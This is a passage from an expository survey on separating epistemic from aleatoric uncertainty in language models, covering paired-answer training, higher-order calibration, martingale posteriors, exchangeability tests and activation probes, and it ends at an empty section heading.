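Johnson and colleagues tested pair prediction on text, which allows far more possible answers than an image classifier has classes. They trained a 19-million-parameter transformer on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π", each answered with a randomly chosen true statement about the digit, such as "That's an even number" or "It is spelled S I X". Early digits came up more often in training than late ones, so the model learned some digits and not others.

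The model had learned that digit 236 is 8, and "That is 8" had a confidence ratio of 0.99. It had not learned digit 2,506. For that digit, the ratio was 0.09 for a statement that it is spelled "seven", 0.28 for a statement that its name has five letters, and 0.53 for "That's an even number". These ratios are close to 1/10, 3/10 and 1/2, the fractions of the ten digits that fit each statement.

The raw probabilities would have been misleading. "That is 8" had a probability of only 0.019 because there are many other ways to describe an 8, while the guess that digit 2,506 is even had a probability of 0.025. Dividing by p(y | y) removes the effect of the choice of wording.

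The researchers sampled 120 statements for each of the first 3,000 digits. Among statements with similar ratios, the share of hallucinations was generally slightly below 1 − C, as the theorem predicts. But some ratios were above 1, which would be impossible for a calibrated model. Statements with ratios just above 1 were usually correct, but a few malformed ones had very large ratios. For digit 236, "Sure, that is spelled with 8 letters" had a ratio of about 15,000. The model gave this mistake a low probability as a first answer and a far lower one as a second answer, so its two predictions were inconsistent.

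Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting answers whose ratio is far above or below 1. This rule produced a hallucination rate similar to or lower than ranking statements by total probability, average probability per token, or the number of other samples with the same meaning.

The task suits the method unusually well. The two answers are independent by construction, and the bound is nearly exact because a given statement is equally likely for every digit it is true of.

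### Frozen Lake

Johnson and colleagues also used pairs to address the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe. In their grid game Frozen Lake, crossing the lake scores slightly better than walking around it, but one patch of the lake is unsafe. The experts always know where the patch is and avoid it. The model, a transformer with 85 million parameters, sees the patch in only half the examples. A model that imitates the experts will sometimes cross the unsafe patch when it cannot see it.

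Each training pair contained two expert routes with the patch in the same place. If the first expert crossed the lake at a given point, that point was safe, so the second was more likely to cross there too. The confidence ratio for a crossing was therefore low when the patch was hidden. A filter that required the ratio to be within 0.05 of 1 rejected the routes across the lake and kept those around it. When the patch was visible, the model's routes crossed the lake as the experts' did, although the filter occasionally rejected a safe path.

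The same calculation works for the two boxes, one of which holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert opens box 1 half the time, but two experts facing the same arrangement always open the same box. The confidence ratio for opening box 1 is 0.5/1 = 0.5, which equals the chance that a model choosing at random finds the prize.

### More than two answers

Pairs of answers reveal only averages and covariances. Ahdritz and colleagues generalise the method to k answers per question, called k-snapshots, and, as k grows without limit, to the full mixture of true distributions. Their predictor outputs a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over possible answer distributions. It is *higher-order calibrated* if, among inputs that receive the same output, the true distributions are spread exactly as that output describes. In the X-ray example, if every scan is ambiguous, the output should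 put all its weight on a 50% chance of needing a cast. If every scan is clear but the model cannot tell which patients need a cast, the output should put half its weight on a 0% chance and half on 100%.

Higher-order calibration makes the standard decomposition correct on average. The average entropy of the distributions in the predicted mixture then equals the average true entropy in the group, and the mutual-information term equals the average reducible loss. For ensembles, the corresponding condition was that the true distribution behaves like the prediction of a randomly chosen member. Snapshots make that condition testable.

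The guarantee does not apply to individual inputs. Suppose half the scans in a group are ambiguous and half are clear, and the model gives them all the same output. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty will be 0.35 nats, which is the correct average, but the true value is 0.69 nats for each ambiguous scan and zero for each clear one. Only a model that can distinguish the ambiguous scans from the clear ones can give more specific estimates.

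With finite k, a developer can check only that the predicted distribution of k-snapshots is right. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that treating the proportions in each snapshot as the true probabilities then adds an error of at most

number of possible answers / (2√k).

This error is the average distance between distributions, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. With two possible answers and k = 100, the error is at most 0.1, equivalent to a difference of 0.05 in the probability of "yes". With ten possible answers, the same bound requires k = 2,500.

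Pairs of answers are still enough for the Brier entropy of a yes-or-no question, which is twice the rate at which two answers disagree. Its epistemic part is four times the corrected variance. In the three groups with a 50% prediction, the total is 1 and the epistemic part is 0, 0.16 and 1, respectively.

The amount of data needed grows quickly with k when there are many possible answers. One method needs no retraining. It sorts inputs into groups by an existing model's predictions, collects snapshots for each group, and uses the observed mix of snapshots as the new output. The table gives the number of snapshots per group that the theorem requires for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability.

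| Possible answers | k | Distinct snapshots | Snapshots needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 2,100 |
| 10 | 2 | 55 | 8,200 |
| 10 | 5 | 2,002 | 280,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 92,378 | 13 million |

These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary. On CIFAR-10H, Ahdritz and colleagues had only 5,000 images for calibration, divided into up to 100 groups, yet the estimates of aleatoric uncertainty kept improving well beyond k = 2. The images with the highest ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty showed objects from unusual angles or in close crops, and people found them easy to identify. Those with the highest aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurred or ambiguous. A few, including one of a cat in someone's arms, looked clear but had divided the annotators.

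A calibrated mixture can also be used to build credal sets with a guarantee about how often they contain p*, which credal sets usually lack. If the predicted mixture is within 0.01 of the true one, and a set holds 90% of the predicted mixture's weight, then enlarging that set by 0.1 in every direction ensures that it contains p* for at least 80% of the inputs in the group.

Later work corrects both the average and the variance that a model reports. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) simulates a group with an average prediction of about 0.5, where some cases have a true probability near 0.5 and others 0.12 or 0.88. Methods that use only single predictions cannot separate these cases, but the second-order correction can, and it lowers the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04. In a test on real labels that audited 5% of the items, the second-order correction found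 46.4 disagreements per 100 audited items, compared with 30.9 for the best first-order correction. An audit with perfect knowledge would have found 49.8.

### Numerical answers

*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) extends pair prediction to numerical answers. Its measure of epistemic uncertainty is the covariance between the two predicted answers, which for a calibrated model equals the variance of the true averages within a group. The paper applies this measure to wind-tunnel and acoustic data, since experimental scientists often repeat measurements anyway.

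Suppose a model cannot distinguish two equally common wind-tunnel conditions, which give average readings of 9 and 11, and the noise in each reading has a variance of 4. The covariance between two independent readings under the same condition is 1, the variance of the two averages. If both conditions averaged 10 but had different amounts of noise, the covariance would be zero, so it would not detect that the model cannot distinguish them.

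Foglia and colleagues also work out the case where the second answer copies the first. In the same example, the covariance becomes 1 + 4 = 5, which is the total variance. Repeating each training answer therefore cannot replace a second measurement, because all the noise would be included in the epistemic uncertainty.

### Who supplies the second answer?

Who answers the question determines what counts as knowledge. Johnson and colleagues explain that the "question" is, in effect, whatever information makes the two answers independent. Anything the two people share becomes part of the question, even if it is never given to the model.

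In the disputed case, where 60% of authors follow one tradition and 40% follow another, a perfect model gives 1812 a probability of 59%. If the two answers in each pair come from unrelated authors, the corrected variance is 0 and the confidence ratio is 1. If they come from one author asked twice, the corrected variance is 0.19 and the ratio is 0.64. The model's prediction and the authors' beliefs are the same in both cases, but the second design counts the disagreement between traditions as information the model lacks.

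This lets developers specify what they want the model to know. If they recruit historians, for example, training will measure what the model lacks relative to the knowledge that historians share. But mistakes that annotators share also count as knowledge. If every annotator relies on the same misprinted reference book, all pairs will agree on 1813, and a model that has learned to answer 1813 will have a confidence ratio of 1.

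Ahdritz and colleagues suggest crowdsourcing as one source of several answers, but note that some outcomes, such as what happens to a patient, occur only once. Existing online text could also supply several answers to historical questions, since many people ask the same ones, but answers to duplicate questions often quote the same page. In forum threads, people can read earlier replies, which may bias the estimate of epistemic uncertainty in either direction. Some people repeat what they have read, which raises the estimate, while others avoid repeating it, which lowers the estimate. If a thread asks for a princess in *Frozen* and nobody repeats a name, then p(Elsa | Elsa) is 0. With a 67% prediction for Elsa, the corrected variance would be 0.67 × (0 − 0.67) = −0.45, which is impossible for a variance. A weaker tendency to avoid repetition could hide a real gap in knowledge without producing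 an obviously impossible value.

Ahdritz and colleagues also propose using a larger teacher model, which can supply any number of independent answers. The results then measure the gap between the student and the teacher. If the teacher never learned the official's birth year and answers 1812 or 1813 at random, a student that predicts 50/50 will have a confidence ratio of 1, because the teacher's epistemic uncertainty counts as aleatoric.

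A teacher's answers may also vary differently from people's, as those of post-trained models tend to. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends collecting at least 500 pairs of one model answer and one human answer to the same prompt, to correct the model's average and spread. That would not be enough here, because measuring how often two people agree requires more than one human answer per prompt. Some evidence also suggests that models are least reliable where people differ. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), ratings by Llama 3.1 (70B) had a rank correlation of 0.43 with human ratings overall, but 0.26 on the 60% of examples where annotators disagreed most. Noisier human ratings on those examples probably explain part of that drop.

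### What a large language model would add

Johnson and colleagues left paired fine-tuning of large models to future work, and no published trial of it on a large language model appears to exist as of late 2026. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) has a similar aim but compares several answers from the model itself. Those answers come from p, not p*, so inferring the source of the uncertainty requires assumptions about what each pattern of answers means.

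The training format would be simple, since a language model can already take a prompt followed by two answers as input. The confidence ratio also handles different wordings without grouping answers by meaning. Suppose the model is evenly split between 1812 and 1813, and half of all writers put "in" before the year. It gives "in 1812" a probability of 0.25 as a first answer and 0.5 as a second, so the ratio is 0.5, as it would be if everyone used the same wording.

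The ratio is harder to interpret if the model is also uncertain about style. Suppose the model assigns all its probability to the correct year, but 90% of writers include "in" for some questions and 10% for others, and the model can't predict which questions are which. The ratio for "in 1812" is then 0.61, even though none of the uncertainty is about the date. Ratios also multiply across independent claims, so long answers tend to have lower ratios. An answer with ten claims, each with a ratio of 0.9, has an overall ratio of 0.35, so a strict filter would reject almost every biography.

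Comparing each token's probability with and without the first answer may help identify which claims in a biography to check. In the π experiment, showing the model the first answer usually raised the probability of the tokens that stated an unknown fact and had little effect on the opening words. However, the theorem about statistical hallucinations covers only whole answers.

Calibration is likely to be the main difficulty. Even the small π model was badly miscalibrated on some malformed sentences, and large models can produce many more kinds of text. The guarantees also require the user's questions to resemble those in the paired data. In a simple one-dimensional test, Johnson and colleagues' network was overconfident on inputs outside its training range. If annotators mostly answer questions about famous people, the confidence ratio may be unreliable for a question about a minor official,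 even when the model is well calibrated on the annotated pairs.

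## Does a sequence model's joint distribution already separate the two?

A language model can predict a second answer without any paired training, because its input can already include a first one. This gives it a joint predictive distribution, meaning the probabilities it assigns to several answers taken together:

p(y₁, y₂) = p(y₁) p(y₂ | y₁).

The information about this distribution is in p(y₂ | y₁), the probability of a second answer when the first is left in the prompt. Sampling the same prompt a thousand times does not reveal it, because each sample starts from the question alone and only improves the estimate of p.

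### Two coins with the same odds

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two beliefs about a coin. Under the first, the coin lands heads with probability 2/3 on every toss. Under the second, there is a 2/3 chance that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails.

| | Heads 2/3 of the time | All heads or all tails |
|---|---|---|
| One toss is tails | 1/3 | 1/3 |
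| Two tosses are both tails | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| Ten tosses are all tails | 1/59,049 | 1/3 |
| Tails, after a first toss of tails | 1/3 | 1 |
| Mutual information between a toss and the bias | 0 | 0.64 nats |

The two beliefs have the same loss on single tosses of different coins, so no amount of such data would favour one over the other, but data that includes two tosses of the same coin can distinguish them.

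The difference also affects what someone should do. Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, imagine a player who wants as many heads as possible and can choose a coin for each toss. Coin A is fair, and coin B is equally likely to always land heads or always land tails. With ten tosses, always choosing A gives 5 heads on average. Tossing B first, then keeping it if it lands heads and switching to A if it lands tails, gives 7.25. A player who looks only at single-toss predictions has no reason to start with B.

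Wen and colleagues show that the problem arises even for a single decision. A service recommends two of four films to a viewer of unknown type. Two of the films each have a 62% chance of pleasing the viewer. The other two each have a 50% chance, but one almost always pleases the first type of viewer and the other almost always pleases the second. If the service recommends the two 62% films, there is about a 13% chance that the viewer likes neither, while the other pair almost always includes a film the viewer likes.

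### Networks built for joint prediction

An ordinary image classifier can't take one label as input when predicting another, so its only joint prediction is the product of its single predictions. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. If the classifier gives each label 50%, the product gives each of the four pairs 25%, whether people disagree about the drawing or the classifier hasn't learned what it shows.

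An epistemic neural network adds a random input z, and uses the same z for every label in a joint prediction:

p(y₁, y₂) = average over z of p_z(y₁) p_z(y₂).

The two labels are independent if the output doesn't depend on z, and they always match if z alone determines whether the label is rabbit or duck. An ensemble is a special case in which z selects a member. The epinet is a version that needs less computation and takes z as input along with features from a large network. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, a single network with an epinet had a lower joint loss than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of the ensemble's networks.

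The quality of a model's single predictions is a poor guide to the quality of its joint ones. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) trained several kinds of network on simulated yes-or-no problems with known probabilities. The table gives each network's KL divergence from the true distribution, in nats, for one input and for ten inputs together.

| Method | One input | Ten inputs |
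|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with a fixed random function added to each member | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Sampling weights from an approximate posterior | 0.122 | 0.947 |

Performance on a sequential decision task correlated closely with the second column but not significantly with the first. An architecture that can represent dependence may still represent the wrong amount. In Johnson and colleagues' tests on human image labels, the epinet greatly underestimated its own error.

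### From simulated answers to a distribution over the unknown

A sequence is exchangeable if its probability does not depend on the order of its items. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if chance first picked a hidden θ and then drew every item independently from the same distribution p_θ:

p(y₁, …, yₙ) = average over θ of p_θ(y₁) × … × p_θ(yₙ).

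For yes-or-no answers, θ is the share of "yes" in the infinite sequence. The joint distribution determines the distribution of θ, so an exchangeable sequence model already contains the kind of second-order distribution that evidential networks try to output directly. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) points out that this distribution can be identified from whole simulated sequences but not from single-step predictions.

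Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, turn this into a procedure. They argue that statistical uncertainty comes from missing observations, since anyone who had seen the whole population would know θ. The procedure fills in the missing part by simulation:

1. Draw the next answer from the model, given the data so far.
2. Add the answer to the data and draw another, until the running average settles.
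3. Record the average, return to the original data and start again.

The distribution of the recorded averages is the *martingale posterior*. In one example, Fong and colleagues started with ten measurements, each with a noise variance of 1. The usual Bayesian posterior for the true mean is centred on 1.84 and has a variance of 0.09. They then simulated 1,000 further measurements in each run. The averages settled at different values in different runs, and the distribution of those values closely matched the posterior. The next measurement has a variance of 1.09, of which 1 comes from noise and 0.09 from uncertainty about the mean. Averaging over a long run removes the noise and leaves only the variance due to uncertainty about the mean.

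For the birth-year question that began this discussion, each run would repeat whichever year came first, so 1812 would make up 100% of the answers in half the runs and 0% in the other half. For the spelling question, every run would average 50% "gray" if the simulated spellings came from unrelated writers.

The procedure does not require a written prior or a formula for p_θ, and it can work without full exchangeability. The predictions need only satisfy the martingale property, meaning that, given the same data, an answer has the same probability at the next step as at any later one. A simulated answer may change the prediction a lot in a single run, but the changes must cancel out on average. In the example of the disputed birth year, a model gives 1812 a probability of 59%. If that rises to 92% after a simulated "1812" and falls to 12% after a simulated "1813", the average across runs is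 still 59%. With values of 97% and 30%, the average would be 70%, so the prediction would have shifted without any new evidence. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

Simulations have to be finite, and *Martingale Posterior Cox Processes* (2026) notes that the usual practice is to stop them at a large number of observations.

### Do language models meet the conditions?

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model a list of random observations, let it continue the list many times, and compared the results with those of an exact Bayesian model. Their checks included whether the average of the simulated values stayed constant along the list, and whether each value was as strongly related to distant values as to the next one, as it should be if the order carries no information.

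With 50 coin flips as data and 25 simulated flips, most models passed, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three biases. With 100 simulated flips, failures were more common. Small errors add up over a long simulation. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100.

The models did worse on other tasks. When the data were 100 draws from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property within 50 simulated draws. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on sentences about whether patients had a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues suggest instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the larger GPT-3 on coin flips.

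They also checked whether the spread between runs shrank at the Bayesian rate as the models saw more data. At that rate, four times as many coin flips should roughly halve the spread. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had few flips. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 were closer to the Bayesian rate.

These tasks resemble random number generation more than question answering. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, therefore had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, writing one letter per line with all earlier letters visible. They could read the exact probability of each letter from the model at every step. For Llama 3.1 8B on a question from CommonsenseQA, the average prediction drifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled. A constant average is necessary but not sufficient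 for the martingale property.

Kim and colleagues found two ways to reduce the drift. One was to ask the question several times in the normal way and put the resulting "seed" answers in the prompt. The other was to fine-tune the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones. The table shows accuracy and calibration error for Llama 3.1 8B, both in percent.

| Source of the prediction | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
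|---|---|---|---|
| Asking once | 61.2 / 24.6 | 80.5 / 12.5 | 78.0 / 10.7 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 46.0 / 17.6 | 62.6 / 16.2 | 50.0 / 12.7 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 61.2 / 12.8 | 80.7 / 12.6 | 78.0 / 19.7 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 62.2 / 15.7 | 80.5 / 8.5 | 77.0 / 6.7 |

The second row makes it hard to accept Kim and colleagues' view that the settled distribution is what the model really believes. Without seeds, the predictions settle, but accuracy on CommonsenseQA falls from 78% to 50%, so asking for repeated answers changes the prediction instead of just revealing it. Seeds restore the accuracy, probably because they show the model how often it gives each answer when asked normally. They also reduce calibration error on one benchmark but nearly double it on another. Kim and colleagues stress that coherent predictions need not be calibrated or true.

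### Models trained on exchangeable sequences

A developer can also train a model on sequences that are exchangeable by design, such as tables of data whose row order does not matter. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) shows that the ordinary prediction loss is then also the right measure of how well the model represents uncertainty about the hidden θ. Each item in such a sequence must be a whole observation, such as a question–answer pair or a document, because the order of the tokens within it matters.

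A transformer's predictions usually depend on the order of its context. Ye and Namkoong removed this dependence by changing which earlier items the network can attend to. In their experiments, this brought simulated posteriors much closer to the correct ones, with 41 times fewer parameters.

Mittal and colleagues prove that such masks do not guarantee exchangeability. In their counterexample, the first two answers are independent, each with a 1/3 chance of being 0 and otherwise 1. The chance that the third answer is 0 is the average of the first two answers. This prediction does not depend on the order of past answers, but it violates the martingale property. If the first answer is 1, the second has a 1/3 chance of being 0, while the third has a 5/6 chance, averaged over the second. In their tests on simulated curves, models with an order-independent mask predicted about 10% worse than standard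 ones on sequences longer than those in training. This does not directly conflict with Ye and Namkoong's result, because Mittal and colleagues measured prediction loss, while Ye and Namkoong compared posteriors.

Many applications of a model trained this way use only its next-step prediction, which mixes the two kinds of uncertainty again. Mittal and colleagues calculate that, even for a perfectly trained model, treating future answers as independent raises the expected loss by the mutual information between each answer and the simulated answers before it. For the coin that is either all heads or all tails, with odds of 2 to 1, the increase is 0.64 nats for every toss after the first.

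Making decisions from next-step predictions can also cause losses that grow without limit. Thompson sampling draws a plausible average reward for each option and picks the option with the highest draw. As data accumulate, the draws for each option should converge, so the method stops choosing bad options. If the draws come from next-step predictions, they include the noise in individual rewards, which never goes away. Suppose one option always pays 0 and the other pays 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Even after learning this exactly, the method would draw a negative value for the better option 16% of the time and pick the worse one. In simulations with two noisy options, using long simulated sequences instead reduced the total loss by up to 60%. In a test of choosing which examples to label, using long sequences reached the same accuracy with nearly ten times fewer labels.

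### Estimators for examples in a prompt

Two methods apply the same idea to in-context learning, where the prompt contains worked examples of a task and the model continues the pattern. *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) first has the model generate further examples, which in effect picks one version of the task. It then samples answers to the user's question from the original prompt and checks whether each is still likely once the generated examples are added to the prompt. The estimated hallucination rate is the share of answers that are unlikely, averaged over many sets of generated examples.

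If a coin lands either always heads or always tails, with even odds of each, the invented tosses all land on the same side. Half of the original answers contradict them, so the estimated rate is 50%. For a fair coin, heads and tails remain equally likely after any number of invented tosses, so the rate is 0.

Jesson and colleagues first tested the estimate on simulated regression problems, where they knew the true rate. The estimate was close to the true rate when there were few examples and too low when there were many. They then tested Llama 2 7B on six text classification tasks, with only five invented examples per run. The estimate matched the error rate for film-review sentiment, subjectivity and news topics. It did not match for pairs of medical questions or two tests of logical inference, and on all three the model did little better than guessing. The method requires the model's predictions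 to be close to those of an ideal learner, so it failed on the tasks where a warning would have been most useful.

Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) avoid long simulations in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*. They add one extra question to the examples, let the model answer it, and measure the entropy of the model's answer to the original question, averaged over its possible answers to the extra one. For a Bayesian learner, this average is never below the aleatoric uncertainty, so the drop in entropy from adding the extra question is a lower bound on the epistemic uncertainty.

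The bound can be loose. Suppose a coin has a flat distribution over its bias, and the extra question is one more toss. Seeing the result moves the prediction from 50/50 to 2/3 for whichever side came up, and the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.64 nats. The drop, calculated from unrounded values, is 0.06 nats, while the true mutual information between the toss and the bias is 0.19. If the coin instead always lands heads or always lands tails, one toss reveals which, and the bound is exact.

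To keep the model close to Bayesian behaviour, Jayasekera and colleagues shuffled the examples, averaged the predictions, and discarded extra questions that shifted the average answer. They tested whether the epistemic score could distinguish questions in a familiar dataset from those in an unfamiliar one. With Qwen2.5 14B, the epistemic score did better than total uncertainty in four of six pairings, but its AUC was below 0.5, which is worse than chance, in three of the six. The results were better on a task in which the model repeatedly chose between five buttons with unknown payoffs. Using epistemic instead of total uncertainty to guide exploration lowered the average loss in four of six settings and the loss in the worst runs in all six.

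### Two answers from one author

All these methods treat dependence between answers as a sign of something unknown about the question. But in ordinary text, answers that appear together usually come from the same document and so share an author. Someone who writes "gray" in one paragraph will almost always write "gray" in the next. A language model that has learned this perfectly gives "gray" a probability of 50% at first and close to 100% after one use. The probability of a birth year rises in the same way once the document has stated it. Within a single document, the joint distribution therefore looks the same for both questions and can't separate them as these methods intend.

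The disputed birth year shows how large the effect can be. If a perfect model simulates long series of answers, each series by a single author, some series follow one tradition and the rest follow the other. The procedure counts all 0.48 nats of information about the author as epistemic uncertainty, although the model has nothing left to learn. The simulated sequence is also exchangeable, so it would pass every test that Falck and colleagues use.

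Copying can produce a similar result without any author at all. Suppose a model starts with even odds on two answers and then repeats past answers in proportion to how often they have occurred, so that the probability of an answer is

(1 + times it has occurred) / (2 + total answers so far).

This rule, known as Pólya's urn, is exchangeable and satisfies the martingale property, and its long-run averages follow the flat distribution Beta(1, 1). Simulating answers from this model would therefore give 0.19 nats of "epistemic" uncertainty on every question, including questions about spelling. Adding five seed answers, split three to two, would lower the figure to 0.07 nats, although the model generated them and they contain no evidence about the question. The check on distant values could detect a model that copied only its most recent answer, but a model that copies overall frequencies passes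 it.

It is not clear how much of the dependence in real language models comes from copying. One hint comes from Jayasekera and colleagues, who found that, of the choices they tried for the extra question, an exact repeat of the original gave the lowest aleatoric estimate. A Bayesian learner could also show this, because a repeat is often the most informative question. But exact repeats also shifted the average prediction more than slightly altered questions did, which would not happen with a Bayesian learner.

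It might help to present the first answer in the prompt as an extract from one reference book and ask what an unrelated book gives. An ideal model would then predict that the books agree on the birth year and that their spellings are independent. However, the comparisons in a model's training data come from writers who had a reason to make them. A historian who quotes two books on the same date often does so because they disagree, so the model may overestimate how often books disagree in general. Training on pairs of independent answers avoids this problem because the developer knows where the second answer came from. Tests of exchangeability use only the model's own output, so they cannot show whether its second answer behaves like one from an unrelated source.

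## Do internal activations reveal more than the outputs?

Ensembles, paired answers and simulated sequences all use models' outputs, but the computation behind an output may also provide evidence. As a network processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A final step turns the last layer's activations for the latest token, known as the hidden state, into the prediction p. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that the hidden state therefore determines p, but different hidden states can produce the same p.

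### How activations escape the impossibility result

The impossibility result applies only to rules that use p alone. The spelling and birth-year questions can get the same 50/50 prediction but produce different hidden states, and a rule that uses those states can tell the questions apart. Researchers usually learn such a rule by keeping the network fixed and training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a label from the network's activations.

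Converting the final hidden state into output probabilities loses the hidden state's overall length, but researchers often assume that the exact probabilities of the whole vocabulary preserve nearly everything else. However, entropy and lists of top answers discard most of the detail in those probabilities, and earlier layers may contain information that never reaches the output.

Access to internal activations doesn't make reducible loss identifiable, because the same activations are still compatible with different true distributions. A probe can help only by separating questions that have the same predictive distribution p but different true distributions.

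Internal activations can reveal epistemic uncertainty only if training has left a trace of it, such as a difference between names the model has often read and names it has not. The training loss depends only on the predictive distribution p, so it does not reward such a trace directly. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable*, Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that it may do so indirectly. To predict text well, a model should repeat an earlier answer if it states a fact but not if it was one choice among many, so it helps to tell the two apart. They trained a network with about 100 million parameters on questions with one-bit answers. Each question began with a marker showing whether its answer was fixed or redrawn every time. For unfamiliar questions of both kinds, the network initially gave each answer a probability near 50%. When the prompt included an answer, the network copied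 it if the marker showed that the answer was fixed, and otherwise left its prediction unchanged. Real text has no such marker, so the experiment shows only that a network can learn the distinction when the text marks it.

Training a probe also requires labels, but nobody can observe reducible loss, so the usual substitute is whether the model's answer was correct. This is a noisy label for ignorance, because a model split evenly between the correct year and a wrong one for each of 100 officials will still get about 50 right.

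### Probes for what is knowable

Ahdritz and colleagues took their labels from a larger model. For the LLaMA models, they used Wikipedia articles created after the training data ended, so that the larger model could not have memorised them. They labelled a token on which the small model had 2 to 3 bits of entropy as knowable if the larger model's entropy was below 0.2 bits, and as unknowable if it was within 0.1 bits of the small model's. They discarded the other tokens in that range.

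Ahdritz and colleagues also balanced the two classes separately for each preceding token, because otherwise a probe could have scored well just by learning that the word after a full stop is hard to predict. They give the example of an article on Robert Oppenheimer, in which the small model split its prediction between "Max", "Arnold" and "Albert" for the first name of his doctoral supervisor, Max Born, while the larger model was much more certain.

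The table gives the AUC for separating the two classes. The probes trained only on Wikipedia.

| Small and large model | Entropy threshold, Wikipedia | Linear probe, Wikipedia | Probe on code | Probe on European Parliament text | Probe on Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

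Activations from the middle layers worked best. Fine-tuning the small model's output layer to imitate the larger model raised the entropy threshold's score only to 0.63–0.75, so the probe's advantage does not come simply from adapting to the text.

Discarding the intermediate tokens makes the task easier. When the researchers kept them and drew a single boundary at 1 bit, accuracy for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from about 85% to 75%. On ordinary text, where the classes are unbalanced, the probes missed too many knowable tokens to be practical. The researchers also compared the probes only with entropy, and the list of candidate answers might have revealed more than entropy does.

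A probe could score highly on this task by recognising only that a question has one answer, without detecting ignorance. That would still be useful, because entropy alone does not show whether a question has one answer. If H(p*) is close to zero, a prediction with 2 or 3 bits of entropy must have a high reducible loss. The probe and the entropy together can therefore identify epistemic uncertainty that neither would identify alone.

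This may explain why activations add much less on trivia, where every question has one answer and a spread-out prediction already suggests an error. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was correct, adding more of the model's internals at each step. For an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, the AUC was 0.871 using the meanings of sampled answers, 0.884 with token probabilities added and 0.908 with hidden states added. For the base model, the same steps gave 0.884, 0.893 and 0.897. On open-ended questions, the hidden states helped most with confident errors, which entropy misses.

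### When both models share a gap

Suppose the small model is uncertain about 100 officials' birth years, and the larger model can correctly give 60 of them. The uncertainty is epistemic in all 100 cases, but the other 40 get the same label as spelling questions. A probe that reproduced the labels perfectly would therefore classify those 40 dates as unknowable. Those officials are probably the most obscure ones, about whom users most need a warning.

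A larger reference model would reduce this problem, but it may have memorised some passages. It would then be certain of every word in them, including words that another writer could easily have chosen differently, and the labels would wrongly count the small model's uncertainty about those words as ignorance. The data also exclude the small model's confident mistakes, because the selection requires it to be uncertain.

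Ahdritz and colleagues tried to avoid relying on the larger model by building questions from Wikidata, a database of facts. A question about who wrote a certain book has one answer, while a request for a book by a certain author can have many. Each question could be labeled directly with its number of correct answers, so gaps in the larger model's knowledge would not matter. However, the researchers could not produce a diverse enough set of prompts or get the models to respond as expected.

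### Doing without labels

The same researchers also propose a test that needs no probe. For each of the model's most likely next tokens, the test builds an input from the prompt completed with that token, a marker for the start of a new document, and the original prompt again. The completed prompt serves as a hint. As in the experiment with one-bit answers, the model should copy the hint if it lacks a fact, but not if several answers are possible. The score is the lowest entropy that any of these hints produces.

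This test compares a first answer with a second one, as the confidence ratio does, but without training on pairs. For LLaMA 7B, the AUC was between 0.68 and 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the original entropy. In one comparison, using no separator instead of the document marker lowered the AUC from 0.68 to 0.56, perhaps because the model then treated both copies as the work of one author. The test failed on the Pythia models, which tended to repeat the hint regardless of the question.

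In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) also avoid training a probe. They ask the model whether it can answer a question, compute the probability of "Yes" from the activations at every layer and at several tokens, and average the results. With the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3, this gave an AUC of 0.65 on TriviaQA and 0.61 on science questions. Using only the last layer and token gave the same rounded scores, so the earlier layers did not improve the ranking in those tests.

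### Features for known and unknown names

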